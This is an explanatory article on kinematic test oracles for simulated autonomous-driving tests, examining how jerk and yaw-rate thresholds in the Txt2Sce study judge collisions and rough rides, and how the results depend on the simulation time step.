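# Test oracles for autonomous driving: collision thresholds and jerk and yaw-rate intervals as smoothness criteria

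## What decides whether a simulated drive went wrong?

An automated driving system (ADS) is software that perceives the road, plans a path and controls a vehicle without a human driver. Developers test these systems mainly in simulation. A program places a virtual car in a scenario, which is a scripted traffic situation with a road, weather and other road users, and records what happens when the ADS drives. A test oracle is the rule or procedure used to decide whether the drive was acceptable.

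A common kind of oracle for automated driving checks the car's measured motion against limits. It reports a collision when a motion signal jumps suddenly past a limit, and a rough ride when the jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) or yaw rate (the rate at which the car's heading turns) leaves a fixed interval. An oracle that judges a run only by such limits is a kinematic oracle, and it relies entirely on the simulator's record of the run.

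### The simulation loop

*Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) says that simulation dominates because testing on real roads is slow, expensive and legally restricted. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2022) point out in *DriveFuzz* that testers can also stage unlikely situations in a simulator, swap one vehicle for another, and automate the whole sequence. Their tool, DriveFuzz, runs on the open-source driving simulator CARLA and generates driving scenarios to find ones that make an autonomous driving system (ADS) misbehave.

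The ADS and the simulator work in a loop. CARLA computes what the sensors of the ego vehicle (the car that the ADS drives) would pick up, such as camera images and laser distance readings. From these the ADS estimates where it is and what surrounds it, plans a path, and converts the path into throttle, steering and brake commands, in the form that CARLA's *Python API tutorial* shows. The simulator applies these commands to the ego vehicle, moves every other road user a little further, and computes the next set of sensor readings. The loop ends when the car reaches its destination or the test program detects a fault.

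Each pass through the loop advances the simulated clock by a time step, written Δt. The example in CARLA's *Configuring the simulation* uses a fixed step of 0.05 seconds, or 20 steps per simulated second. According to CARLA's *Synchrony and time-step*, the physics no longer stays in sync with the clock when steps exceed 0.1 seconds. By default, the simulator runs ahead without waiting for the test program, but in synchronous mode it waits for that program's signal before each step, so a slow ADS need not fall behind.

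After each step, the test program can read the car's location, acceleration and angular velocity, which are among the values listed in CARLA's *Python API reference*. The values recorded at each step make up the log, or trace, of the run.

### The oracle problem

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) defines a test oracle as a function that takes what a tester did to a system and what the tester observed, and returns true (acceptable) or false. The function may be partial, with no answer for some cases. The oracle for a program that squares numbers is trivial, since it only has to check that, for example, an input of 7 gives 49.

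Driving has no such formula. If a pedestrian steps onto the road 40 metres ahead, the ADS can brake early and gently, brake later and harder, or slow down and steer around, and all of these may be acceptable. Small differences can also grow through the loop. A car that brakes one time step earlier is in a slightly different place at the next step, so its cameras deliver different images, which lead to different commands. Two acceptable drives through the same scenario can therefore drift apart for the rest of the run. Comparing either of them with a recorded "correct" trajectory shows how far the two trajectories differ, but not whether the drive went wrong.

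The test oracle problem, as Barr and colleagues describe it, is the difficulty of telling right behaviour from wrong for a given input. They trace the term "test oracle" to a 1978 paper by William Howden, and they argue that the problem has received much less attention than generating test inputs, even though it holds back test automation as a whole. ADS testing today seems to have a similar imbalance. In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) reviewed research together with 21 practitioners at a car company, and they list the lack of established acceptance criteria among the reasons ADS testing remains hard. Yet of the 17 papers they selected as relevant to the practitioners' two most pressing questions, 16 propose ways to generate difficult scenarios.

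Testers therefore fall back on properties that any acceptable drive should have, whichever path the car takes. DriveFuzz checks for three kinds of misbehaviour at every frame: a collision with any object, a traffic violation (speeding, leaving the lane or running a red light), and standing still for more than 60 seconds without a legitimate reason such as a traffic light. Limits on motion follow the same idea. Jahangirova, Stocco and Tonella (2020), in *Quality Metrics and Oracles for Autonomous Vehicles Testing*, write an oracle of this type as

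$$O(x) = \big(m_1(x) \le t_1\big) \wedge \dots \wedge \big(m_n(x) \le t_n\big)$$

where x is a stretch of road, each m is a quantity measured there, each t is its threshold, and ∧ means "and". The stretch passes only if every quantity stays within its threshold. For a quantity that falls as driving gets worse, the inequality points the other way.

### The motion quantities

An oracle can compute most of these quantities with finite differences, dividing the change between two successive rows of the log by the time between them. It can also read acceleration and turning rate directly from CARLA, but finite differences work with any simulator that logs position and heading. In the table, k is the row number in the log.

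| Quantity | Meaning | Unit | Value at row k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position (x, y) | Where the car is on the map | m | from the log |
| Speed v | Distance covered per second | m/s | $\sqrt{(x_k-x_{k-1})^2+(y_k-y_{k-1})^2}\,/\,\Delta t$ |
| Acceleration a | Rate of change of speed | m/s² | $(v_k-v_{k-1})/\Delta t$ |
| Jerk j | Rate of change of acceleration | m/s³ | $(a_k-a_{k-1})/\Delta t$ |
| Heading ψ | Direction in which the car points | degrees | from the log |
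| Yaw rate ω | Rate of change of heading | °/s | $(\psi_k-\psi_{k-1})/\Delta t$ |
| Lateral acceleration | Sideways acceleration in a steady turn | m/s² | $v_k \cdot \omega_k \cdot \pi/180$ |

The factor π/180 in the last row converts degrees to radians. Here is an invented log of a car that starts to brake on a gentle bend, with a time step of 0.05 seconds:

| Time (s) | Speed (m/s) | Acceleration (m/s²) | Jerk (m/s³) | Heading (°) | Yaw rate (°/s) | Lateral acceleration (m/s²) |
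|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 10.00 | – | – | 0.0 | – | – |
| 0.05 | 10.00 | 0.0 | – | 0.2 | 4.0 | 0.70 |
| 0.10 | 9.95 | −1.0 | −20 | 0.4 | 4.0 | 0.69 |
| 0.15 | 9.85 | −2.0 | −20 | 0.6 | 4.0 | 0.69 |
| 0.20 | 9.70 | −3.0 | −20 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 0.68 |
| 0.25 | 9.55 | −3.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.67 |

The speed falls by 0.05 m/s in 0.05 seconds between the second and third rows, so the acceleration is −1.0 m/s². It was zero one row earlier, so the jerk is −1.0 divided by 0.05, or −20 m/s³. In the last row the car is still slowing at 3 m/s², but the jerk is back to zero because the deceleration has stopped growing. Jerk shows when braking begins, but not how hard the car brakes after that. The lateral acceleration falls slightly even though the yaw rate is constant, because the car is slowing down through the bend.

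Jerk is also a delicate thing to calculate. It is a difference of differences, and in terms of speed it equals

$$j_k = \frac{v_k - 2v_{k-1} + v_{k-2}}{\Delta t^2}$$

With a time step of 0.05 seconds, the denominator in the jerk formula is 0.0025, so an error in any of the three speeds is multiplied by at least 400. If the middle speed is off by one centimetre per second, the jerk is off by 8 m/s³. Yaw rate can also be wrong when the heading passes through 360°. A car whose heading changes from 359° to 1° has turned by 2°, but plain subtraction gives −358°, which at this time step produces a yaw rate of −7,160 degrees per second.

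Papers differ in what they call these quantities and sometimes in how they define them. Jahangirova and colleagues call jerk "acceleration speed", and found only one use of it in the papers on human driving they surveyed. Their "lateral acceleration" is the second time derivative of the car's distance from the centre of its lane. By this definition, a car that stays exactly in the centre of its lane through a tight bend has zero lateral acceleration, even though its passengers feel a clear sideways pull. Here the term always refers to that sideways pull.

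### False alarms and missed failures

An oracle can raise a false alarm by flagging a run in which nothing was wrong, or miss a failure by passing a run in which something was wrong. Barr and colleagues describe the corresponding ideals using a ground truth, an imaginary judge that always gives the right answer. An oracle is sound if every run it accepts is truly acceptable, which rules out missed failures, and complete if it accepts every truly acceptable run, which rules out false alarms. An oracle can easily be sound by rejecting every run, or complete by accepting every run, but in general no oracle can be both.

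A single threshold can't separate good drives from bad ones when their scores overlap. Jahangirova and colleagues give a small made-up example in which one metric is measured on two stretches of road. A good driving model scores 0.4 and 0.9, and a damaged version of it scores 1.4 and 0.5. A threshold of 0.9 passes both good drives but catches the damaged model on only the first stretch. A threshold of 0.4 catches the damaged model on both stretches but also flags the good drive that scored 0.9. No threshold gets all four right, because a good drive scored 0.9 and a bad one scored 0.5.

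Kim and colleagues had to make a choice of this sort when they counted hard braking, which DriveFuzz uses to rank scenarios rather than to fail them. The US road safety agency NHTSA had used cut-offs between 0.4 and 0.6 g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 m/s². Other studies had settled on 0.5. Kim and colleagues took 0.6, so a stop at 0.5 g does not count as hard braking in DriveFuzz, though it would at the lower end of NHTSA's range. (The car in the log above reaches about 0.3 g.)

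Whether to risk more false alarms or more missed failures depends on the consequences of each. After a false alarm, an engineer spends time replaying a harmless run, whereas a missed failure leaves a fault in the software. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) compare similar errors in a method that switches between a fast, crude simulator and a slow, detailed one. If a failure occurs only in the crude simulator, the search for dangerous scenarios wastes effort on it. If it would have occurred only in the detailed simulator, the search misses a genuine failure, which they consider worse. Their method uses the crude simulator only when a learned model predicts, with confidence above a set threshold, that the two would agree. Raising the threshold reduces misses but takes more computing time. A verdict can also be wrong when the limits are well chosen, because the two simulators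 model sensors and physics differently and the same oracle can therefore return different verdicts on the same scenario.

### Why the check has to be cheap

Without an automatic oracle, a person has to watch each run, which is feasible for a few dozen drives. The experiments of Sorokin and colleagues took more than 27,000 test executions. At one minute per run, watching 27,000 runs would take 450 hours, or more than eleven 40-hour weeks. *Txt2Sce* (Ji, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested one ADS on 1,832 scenarios, and even that is a lot to watch.

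Having a viewer judge each simulated drive would also often make the search too slow. Sorokin and colleagues use an evolutionary algorithm that runs a group of scenarios, keeps the most critical ones, recombines and alters their parameters (such as the car's speed or the distance at which a pedestrian starts to cross), and runs the new group. In one set-up, it ran groups of 20 scenarios for three hours. Each trace gets a verdict from the oracle and a continuous score, such as the smallest distance between the ego vehicle and any other road user. The algorithm needs the scores of one group before it can build the next. A detailed simulation already takes from tens of seconds to several minutes per scenario, and a slow evaluation would add to that time for every scenario.

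A kinematic oracle adds almost no computation. A 30-second drive at 20 steps per second has 600 rows, and each row needs a few subtractions and comparisons. This kind of check also doesn't depend on how the ADS works inside. DriveFuzz needs no source code because it controls only the scenario and monitors only the vehicle's physical state, so Kim and colleagues could use it on two quite different driving systems.

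However, running many simulations can produce many false alarms when a single row over the limit is enough to flag a run. Suppose a limit wrongly flags one row in 10,000, and these errors are independent. A sound run of 600 rows then has a chance of $1 - 0.9999^{600}$, or about 6%, of raising a false alarm, and 27,000 sound runs would produce nearly 1,600 of them. Real errors tend to cluster in neighbouring rows, so fewer runs would be flagged, but an engineer could still have hundreds of harmless drives to replay.

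## How do collision, jerk and yaw-rate limits produce a verdict on a run?

Txt2Sce, which Ji and colleagues released in September 2025, turns written accident reports into simulated driving tests. They used it to test Autoware, an open-source autonomous driving system, in the CARLA simulator. Txt2Sce's oracle uses a jerk threshold to detect collisions, intervals of jerk and yaw rate to detect rough rides, and a few checks on whether the car did what it was supposed to do. Ji and colleagues give a number for every motion limit, so a reader can work out most of the verdict by hand.

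### From accident reports to test runs

Companies that test automated cars in California must report their accidents to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, and each report ends with a description in ordinary language. Ji and colleagues collected 387 reports from 2019 to April 2024 and removed rear-end collisions by keyword search, which left 180. They used DeepSeek, a large language model, to extract the other road users, their positions relative to the automated car, their actions in order, and any obstacles. They then grouped similar accidents, kept one from each group, and dropped cases with neither another road user nor an obstacle, as well as cases whose events all occurred within another case. This left 33 seed scenarios.

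DeepSeek got the number and type of road users right in over 95% of cases, but their positions in only 87.8% and their actions in 90.2%. Ji and colleagues corrected the errors by hand. Where a report left out a detail, they filled in a default, such as 6 m/s for the speed of another car. All 33 seeds ran in CARLA, and 31 matched the original report. In the other two, another road user acted at the wrong time.

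Txt2Sce then multiplies the seeds. It cuts each one into blocks (weather, other road users, traffic signals, events and obstacles), makes altered versions of each block, and puts the blocks back one at a time in a fixed order. The result is a tree in which every scenario consists of its parent plus one more block. If the first block has $M_1$ versions, the second $M_2$, and so on up to n blocks, the tree contains

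$$M_1 + M_1 M_2 + \dots + M_1 M_2 \cdots M_n$$

scenarios. Most blocks have two versions, so a tree with six blocks would hold 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 64 = 126 scenarios. The 33 actual trees held 4,373 files between them, or about 133 each. To save computing time, Ji and colleagues grouped similar scenarios and kept a random half of each group. They ended up with 1,832 scenarios that would run.

The tree helps find causes. If the car behaves well in the parent scenario and badly in the child, the added block probably triggered the fault. But the tree also makes the 1,832 runs far from independent. If one bend on a seed's route makes the car exceed a limit, the car will probably exceed it in most of the scenarios grown from that seed.

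Txt2Sce writes its scenarios in OpenSCENARIO, a standard format for describing traffic situations, and a CARLA program called ScenarioRunner executes them. Txt2Sce varies maximum speed, acceleration limits, vehicle size and the shape of manoeuvres, but according to CARLA's *OpenSCENARIO Support*, ScenarioRunner ignores the entries for a vehicle's performance and outer dimensions and makes every lane change linear. Unless Ji and colleagues modified ScenarioRunner, some of these variations would have had no effect on the simulated traffic.

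### Safety, smoothness and smartness

OpenSCENARIO 1.0 doesn't define pass/fail criteria for tests, so testers have to supply their own. Ji and colleagues look for unexpected behaviour in three dimensions, which they call safety, smoothness and smartness.

For safety, Ji and colleagues check for collisions. A car that hits something usually slows down far more abruptly than braking alone could slow it, so its acceleration changes sharply within a few milliseconds. They therefore flag a collision when jerk goes beyond ±300 m/s³, a threshold they base on a study of head-on crashes. ScenarioRunner has its own collision test, but they describe only the jerk rule.

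Smoothness is about the comfort of passengers and the stability of the car. Ji and colleagues use jerk to judge how the car speeds up and slows down, and yaw rate to judge how it turns. They average both signals over the preceding second to even out short fluctuations:

$$\bar{s}_k = \frac{s_k + s_{k-1} + \dots + s_{k-N+1}}{N}$$

Here s is either signal, k is the row number, and N is the number of rows in one second of the log. The averages must stay within limits that Ji and colleagues take from two studies of public transport.

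Smartness covers failures to understand the situation or to decide sensibly. The car fails if it never sets off, doesn't complete its route, ignores a traffic light or hits a static object in plain view. Ji and colleagues give no numerical limits for these checks, such as how long a car may stand still before it counts as never setting off.

| Dimension | What the oracle checks | Limit | Averaging |
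|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Jerk, calculated over 5–15 milliseconds | ±300 m/s³ | none |
| Smoothness | Jerk | 0 to 0.9 m/s³ | one second |
| Smoothness | Yaw rate | −10 to 10 °/s | one second |
| Smartness | Setting off, reaching the goal, responding to signals and obstacles | no number given | – |

Ji and colleagues sort their findings into five categories. One covers collisions, one covers smoothness issues, and three cover smartness, which they split into failures to start, misread signals or obstacles, and planning failures. A planning failure can mean that the car stopped halfway, missed its stopping point or parked outside the lane. A run can have both a planning failure and a smoothness issue, but no other categories overlap.

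### The verdict, step by step

Ji and colleagues describe Txt2Sce as open source, but the web page that presents their paper has no link to the code. The following pseudocode is a reconstruction from their description:

```
N = number of rows in one second

compute jerk[k] and yaw[k] (the yaw rate) for every row k of the log

if the car never sets off:
    return "failure to start"

if |jerk[k]| > 300 in any row k:
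    return "collision"

if the car misreads a signal or an obstacle:
    return "misread signal or obstacle"

findings = empty list

if the car does not reach its goal properly:
    add "planning failure" to findings

for each row k with a full second of data behind it:
    J = average of jerk over the last N rows
    Y = average of yaw over the last N rows
    if J < 0 or J > 0.9 or Y < -10 or Y > 10:
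        add "smoothness issue" to findings
        stop checking rows

return findings        # an empty list means the run passes
```

The invented car that brakes on a gentle bend has a jerk of −20 m/s³, far from the collision threshold, and a yaw rate of 4 °/s, well within the interval. If it was travelling steadily before it braked, three of the 20 rows in the last second of the log have a jerk of −20 m/s³ and the rest have zero, so the average jerk is −60/20, or −3 m/s³. The oracle reports a smoothness issue, although the car brakes at only about half of DriveFuzz's cut-off for hard braking.

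Suppose the car hits a wall at the end of that log and loses its remaining 9.55 m/s in a single time step. The acceleration in that row is −9.55 divided by 0.05, or −191 m/s². One row earlier it was −3 m/s², so the jerk is −3,760 m/s³, more than twelve times the threshold. The oracle returns "collision", and the rough braking beforehand no longer affects the verdict.

The order of the checks is a guess. Most of the categories exclude each other, so the oracle needs a rule for runs that fit several, but Ji and colleagues don't state one. For example, a car that drives into a parked van could fit two categories. Under their definition of smartness, hitting a visible static object is a failure to interpret obstacles, but in their results a crash into a static object is a collision. A different order would move some runs between categories without changing how many fail.

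It is also unclear whether the oracle uses jerk with its sign. Taken literally, an interval that starts at zero rules out any second in which the car's acceleration falls overall, and this happens whenever a car begins to brake. Ji and colleagues may have used absolute values instead. The braking car above would fail in both cases, but a gentler one might not. For comparison, the current version of Autoware plans its speed with default jerk limits of −0.5 and 1.0 m/s³, as listed in the Autoware Foundation's *Velocity Smoother*. With signed jerk, an oracle with the interval [0, 0.9] could fault that planner for slowing down exactly as its designers intended. With absolute values, only the range from 0.9 to 1.0 would be in dispute. (Ji and colleagues tested an older version, whose settings may have been different.)

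The time step is the other important unknown. Ji and colleagues report calculating jerk over 5 to 15 milliseconds, which requires a log with rows at least that close together. According to the Autoware Foundation, the current interface between Autoware and CARLA uses a default step of 50 milliseconds. CARLA itself sets no fixed step by default. It splits each step into physics substeps of at most 10 milliseconds, but a test program that reads the car's state once per full step misses the substeps. Jerk reaches 300 m/s³ when acceleration changes by 3 m/s² within 10 milliseconds, or by 15 m/s² within 50. Repeating the experiment therefore requires the step as well as the threshold.

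### The 1,788 findings

Ji and colleagues report 1,788 unexpected behaviours from the 1,832 runs. The right-hand column of this table is recalculated from their counts.

| Unexpected behaviour | Count | Printed share | Share of 1,788 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to start | 185 | 10.4% | 10.3% |
| Misread signal or obstacle | 58 | 3.3% | 3.2% |
| Collision | 179 | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| Planning failure | 223 | 12.6% | 12.5% |
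| Smoothness issue | 1,143 | 64.8% | 63.9% |

The printed shares add up to 101.3%, and each is slightly higher than its count divided by 1,788. Ji and colleagues probably divided by the number of runs with at least one finding, which is smaller than 1,788 if some runs had both a planning failure and a smoothness issue. If 25 runs had both, the total would be 1,763, which reproduces four of the five printed shares. The fifth, for failures to start, would come to 10.5%, which doesn't match the printed figure.

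If this explanation is right, only 69 of the 1,832 runs passed. Even if every planning failure had coincided with a smoothness issue, the oracle would still have flagged 1,565 runs, or 85% of them. With so few passing runs, it is harder to find causes by comparing a scenario with its parent. Often a developer can only compare two failed runs and ask why they failed differently.

Nearly two thirds of the findings come from the smoothness intervals. Adding collisions, which are detected by the jerk threshold, brings the findings based on motion limits to 1,322, or 74%. Excluding failures to start, misread signals or obstacles, and collisions leaves 1,410 runs that could have been judged rough, and the oracle judged 1,143 of them rough, or 81%. Either Autoware drives badly in four out of five such scenarios, or the limits are too strict for ordinary driving. The counts are compatible with both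 explanations, and Ji and colleagues don't say how many of the runs broke the jerk limit and how many the yaw-rate limit.

The analysis uses lift to find which scenario features go with each kind of failure. Lift is a failure's rate in runs with a given feature divided by its rate across all runs, so a lift of 2 means the failure is twice as common in those runs as overall. Smoothness issues often arose when another vehicle suddenly changed lanes or turned and Autoware braked unevenly. The uneven braking could come from a weakness in Autoware's planning, but some of it may have been the right response to a car cutting in, and a jerk limit alone can't distinguish the two cases.

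Scenarios with two other road users produced 62.5% of the collisions, although they were only about half as common as scenarios with one. If nearly all the remaining collisions happened in scenarios with one, adding a second road user made a collision about three times as likely.

The effect of weather is harder to judge. Ji and colleagues found that 73.7% of collisions happened in rain or fog, and they conclude that Autoware performs poorly in low visibility and on slippery roads. However, they don't report what share of all runs had rain or fog. If sun, rain and fog were equally common, two thirds of the collisions would happen in rain or fog even if weather had no effect.

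### The defects behind the failures

Ji and colleagues also searched Autoware's source code for the causes of some failures, and they describe three defects in detail.

One bug, in path planning, sometimes kept the car from setting off when it started in the opposite lane. Autoware has a global planner, which chooses the overall route, and a local planner, which works out the next stretch. When a route needed several lane changes, the global planner produced several paths, each with its own number. The local planner waits until the number of the path it is following matches the number of the global path. With several paths, the two numbers could stay mismatched forever, leaving the program in a loop and the car standing still.

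Another defect concerns the order in which Autoware's programs start. Complex scenarios take longer to load, so the destination sometimes arrived after the control programs had started. These programs could not recover from a late path and kept waiting. Ji and colleagues changed Autoware's launch files to enforce a proper order so that their experiments could continue.

The remaining defect appeared on wet roads. Autoware applied high throttle and a large steering angle together, the front wheels slipped, and the car didn't move. Autoware's control software doesn't check whether the tyres can deliver the forces a command requires.

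In all three cases the car failed to start. A stationary car has zero jerk and zero yaw rate, both within the smoothness intervals, so these runs would have passed the motion limits. A much simpler check, whether the car had moved, caught the failures. Ji and colleagues call their examples representative, so they may have found other defects, but they do not trace any of the 1,143 smoothness issues or 179 collisions to a specific fault in the code.

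The version they tested, Autoware.AI, was also out of date. According to the Autoware Foundation's *Autoware.AI* page, support ended in 2022 and the foundation accepts no further changes. Ji and colleagues criticise two earlier methods for relying on a simulator that nobody has actively maintained since the same year. The foundation lists tight coupling between modules and very low test coverage among the old version's weaknesses. The path-planning and start-up defects are consistent with tight coupling, since each arises where one module depends on another. These weaknesses make a high number of failures less surprising, and that number is weak evidence about the current version, which the foundation developed separately.

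Under threats to validity, Ji and colleagues discuss whether the seed scenarios match the accident reports and whether the method would work with other simulators and kinds of report, but they don't discuss the thresholds. Three of them independently checked every seed scenario against its report, but they describe no such check of the verdicts. We therefore don't know how many of the 1,143 rough rides would have felt rough to a passenger.

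## Can a collision be read from a jump in jerk?

Txt2Sce's collision rule draws on airbag control. An airbag controller has to detect a crash from the car's own motion within a few hundredths of a second, and some carmakers use jerk for this. A test oracle, by contrast, can read the whole log after the drive, but the log's rows are usually much further apart in time than a crash sensor's readings.

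### The crash pulse

A car that hits something decelerates for roughly a tenth of a second while its front crumples. Engineers call the deceleration over that time the crash pulse and measure it with accelerometers inside the car. *Evaluation and characterization of crash-pulses for head-on collisions* (Sequeira and Brandmeier, 2018) describes three collisions within every crash. The car hits the obstacle, the occupant hits the car's interior, and the occupant's organs hit the inside of the body.

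Airbags and seat belts soften the second collision, but they must be timed precisely. A typical driver's airbag takes 30 milliseconds to inflate and sits about five inches (13 cm) from the driver. A common rule of thumb is that it should fire 30 milliseconds before the driver has moved those five inches forward. An airbag that fires much too early protects about as well as none, and one that fires late can injure the driver as it inflates.

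The controller therefore has to judge from the start of the pulse how severe the crash will be. It can derive several quantities from the measured acceleration a:

$$\Delta v = \int a\,dt, \qquad x = \iint a\,dt\,dt, \qquad j = \frac{da}{dt}$$

Delta-v (Δv), the change in the car's velocity caused by the impact, is the usual measure of crash severity. According to Sequeira and Brandmeier, all carmakers use it to decide when to fire airbags, and almost 90% of frontal driver airbags deploy once it exceeds 24 km/h. The displacement x indicates how far the front has crumpled, and some carmakers start their crash algorithm when it changes by a set amount. Jerk shows a sudden deceleration before the car has lost much speed, which is useful when the decision must be made within milliseconds.

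Jerk magnifies small errors in the signal, so engineers filter the deceleration first and then, as Sequeira and Brandmeier note, usually calculate jerk only every 5 to 15 milliseconds. Txt2Sce uses the same interval.

### Head-on crashes at 64 km/h

Sequeira and Brandmeier studied how the crash pulse changes when two cars collide with only part of their fronts. Using the finite element method, they divided a model of a 2010 Toyota Yaris into about 378,000 small pieces and calculated how each one deformed. In each simulation, one Yaris hit an identical stationary one at 64 km/h, with an overlap of between 15% and 100% of the car's width. They recorded the deceleration at the centre of gravity and filtered out vibrations above 180 Hz.

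At full overlap, the deceleration built up within about 15 milliseconds, stayed near its maximum for another 40, and then fell to zero. At 15% overlap, the deceleration stayed at about 0.1 g until roughly 30 milliseconds after first contact, because the cars were crushing only soft parts such as plastic bumpers and lights. It then rose steeply when the rigid structures met. Sequeira and Brandmeier conclude that the front airbags and belts should act 15 to 25 milliseconds later in crashes with a small overlap. The total change in velocity varied much less than the timing: it was about 10.5 m/s for some overlaps and about 9.2 m/s for the others.

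They report no jerk values, but their description allows a rough estimate. To lose 9 to 10 m/s in a pulse of that shape, the fully overlapping car must have decelerated at roughly 130 to 220 m/s². Reaching that level in 15 milliseconds takes an average jerk of around 10,000 m/s³, about thirty times Txt2Sce's threshold. In the crash with 15% overlap, the car at first decelerates no harder than in gentle braking, and a large jerk appears only when the rigid parts meet. This delay matters a great deal for triggering an airbag, but it doesn't affect an oracle that reads the log afterwards.

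So crashes like these are easy to detect. An oracle is more likely to go wrong on slow collisions and collisions with something light, neither of which Sequeira and Brandmeier simulated.

### The origin of 300 m/s³

For their collision check, Ji and colleagues cite the 2020 journal version of Sequeira and Brandmeier's study of head-on crashes. The version written for the 2019 World Conference on Transport Research gives the interval of 5 to 15 milliseconds, but not the figure of 300 or any other jerk threshold. The journal version has the same title and is also ten pages long, so it probably doesn't add one. Ji and colleagues may have chosen the number themselves, since no other source for it is apparent.

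The study was also not designed to produce such a threshold. Sequeira and Brandmeier simulated only crashes and compared them with each other to find the best moment to fire an airbag. Separating crashes from ordinary driving requires data on both, and the ordinary driving must include emergency stops, kerbs and potholes.

Txt2Sce also appears to leave out the filtering, since it describes no filter for its collision check. Ji and colleagues could hardly have used the same filter, because its 180 Hz cut-off requires more than 360 readings per second, and a log with a 50-millisecond step has only 20.

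### One threshold, many meanings

Suppose a car drives at constant speed and loses Δv in an impact that falls entirely within one time step. Dividing Δv by the time step gives the jump in acceleration, and dividing by it again gives the jerk:

$$|j| = \frac{\Delta v}{\Delta t^2}$$

The smallest speed loss that reaches the threshold is therefore 300 · Δt². A car that starts to brake reaches the threshold when its acceleration changes by 300 · Δt.

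| Time step | Speed loss that reaches 300 m/s³ | Change in acceleration that reaches 300 m/s³ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 0.0075 m/s | 1.5 m/s² |
| 10 ms | 0.03 m/s | 3 m/s² |
| 15 ms | 0.07 m/s | 4.5 m/s² |
| 50 ms | 0.75 m/s | 15 m/s² |
| 100 ms | 3 m/s | 30 m/s² |

The speed loss needed to register a "collision" grows a hundredfold as the time step increases from 10 to 100 milliseconds. Even within the range that Ji and colleagues give, from 5 to 15 milliseconds, it grows ninefold. At 5 milliseconds, the required speed loss is so small that rounding can register as a "collision". If the log stores speed to two decimal places, a change of 0.01 m/s produces a jerk of 400 m/s³.

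The formula assumes that the impact fits into one step and that the signal is unfiltered. The first assumption is reasonable for a simulator that treats cars as rigid bodies, since nothing crumples and the speed changes almost at once. Real crash pulses last longer, and with steps of 5 or 10 milliseconds they spread over many rows. Even an instantaneous impact can be split between two rows, depending on how the simulator times its updates. If each row gets half the speed loss, the largest jerk is halved, so the car has to lose twice as much speed to reach the threshold.

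### A pedestrian and a brake command

Take a car of 1,500 kg that hits a standing pedestrian of 75 kg at 10 m/s (36 km/h). Assume a perfectly inelastic impact, meaning that car and pedestrian move on together at the same speed. Momentum is conserved, so their common speed is

$$\frac{1500 \cdot 10}{1500 + 75} \approx 9.52 \text{ m/s}$$

and the car loses about 0.48 m/s. With a time step of 50 milliseconds, the jerk is 0.48/0.0025, or about 190 m/s³. The oracle doesn't report a collision, although a pedestrian has been hit at a speed that can kill. At this time step, the car would have to be travelling at nearly 16 m/s, or 57 km/h, before the rule noticed the impact. (If the pedestrian bounces off instead, the car loses somewhat more speed and the limit is lower.)

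A car can receive an emergency-stop command without hitting anything. If the simulator carries out the command at once, the acceleration might change by 8 m/s² in a single step. With a 10-millisecond step, the jerk is 800 m/s³ and the oracle reports a collision, but with a 50-millisecond step, the jerk is 160 m/s³ and the run passes.

| Time step | Jerk when hitting the pedestrian | Jerk when braking | What a limit of 300 m/s³ flags |
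|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 19,000 m/s³ | 1,600 m/s³ | both |
| 10 ms | 4,800 m/s³ | 800 m/s³ | both |
| 30 ms | 530 m/s³ | 270 m/s³ | only the impact |
| 50 ms | 190 m/s³ | 160 m/s³ | neither |
| 100 ms | 48 m/s³ | 80 m/s³ | neither |

For these two events, the limit gives the right answers only if the time step is between about 27 and 40 milliseconds. At 10 milliseconds, any limit between 800 and 4,800 would separate the impact from the braking. At 50 milliseconds, the two jerk values are too close for any limit to separate them reliably, and at 100 milliseconds the braking produces the larger jerk.

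Brakes on a real car need time to build up force, so braking does not take full effect in one step. Criticality Metrics' *Longitudinal Jerk (LongJ)*, an entry in an online catalogue of measures for dangerous traffic situations, lists 1.44 g per second for automatic emergency braking, a value from a UN regulation. At this rate, about 14 m/s³, a car takes more than half a second to reach a deceleration of 8 m/s². Simulated brakes can be more abrupt. *OSC2Runner* (2026), which presents a tool for running scenarios in CARLA, describes the jerk in its hardest stop on dry asphalt as near-instantaneous impulses, but after filtering, the values ranged from −9 to +12 m/s³. Filtering can account for such low values, because a jump of 8 m/s² spread evenly over one second has a jerk of 8 m/s³.

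A filter also lowers the spike from an impact. With a 10-millisecond time step, averaging the acceleration over 100 milliseconds divides the jerk spikes from the pedestrian impact and the braking by ten, to about 480 and 80 m/s³, so the limit of 300 m/s³ happens to separate them. With a 50-millisecond step, the same average gives 95 and 80 m/s³, and the limit misses the impact. A jerk threshold therefore means little unless its user also states the time step and the filter.

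Collisions with other cars are easier to detect because the other car is heavy. If the car in the example runs into a stationary car of equal mass, it loses half its speed, or 5 m/s, and the jerk at a time step of 50 milliseconds is 2,000 m/s³. But the limit can still miss a gentle rear-end collision. At 50 milliseconds, it misses any inelastic impact between cars of equal mass whose speeds differ by less than 1.5 m/s, and at 100 milliseconds by less than 6 m/s. Ji and colleagues report frequent rear-end crashes, a type in which the difference in speed is often small.

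Sideswipes are even harder to detect if the oracle calculates jerk from speed alone. Suppose another vehicle pushes a car travelling at 10 m/s sideways, adding 1 m/s of sideways velocity. The car's speed rises only from 10 to 10.05 m/s, which gives a jerk of 20 m/s³ with 50-millisecond time steps. The jerk would be 400 m/s³ if calculated from the sideways velocity.

The 179 collisions found with Txt2Sce are therefore hard to interpret. If the log had a 50-millisecond step, the count probably leaves out many impacts with cyclists, whom Txt2Sce substitutes for cars in some scenarios. If the step was 5 to 15 milliseconds, as the description implies, some of the 179 may be emergency stops in which Autoware hit nothing.

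### What crash recorders use

Carmakers and regulators have dealt with a similar problem in event data recorders, devices that save a car's motion data around the time of a crash. Their main trigger is delta-v over a fixed period. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations, a recorder must save an event when the car's velocity changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, or when an airbag or similar restraint deploys. The international rules in UNECE's *UN Regulation No 160* (2021) use almost the same limit and add the activation of a system that protects pedestrians, such as a bonnet that pops up. (UNECE is the UN's Economic Commission for Europe.)

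A fixed period makes the trigger far less sensitive to the time step, because the change in velocity over 150 milliseconds is about the same however many rows the log has in that period, as long as it has several. Hard braking doesn't set off the trigger, since a car braking at 8 m/s² loses only 4.3 km/h in that time.

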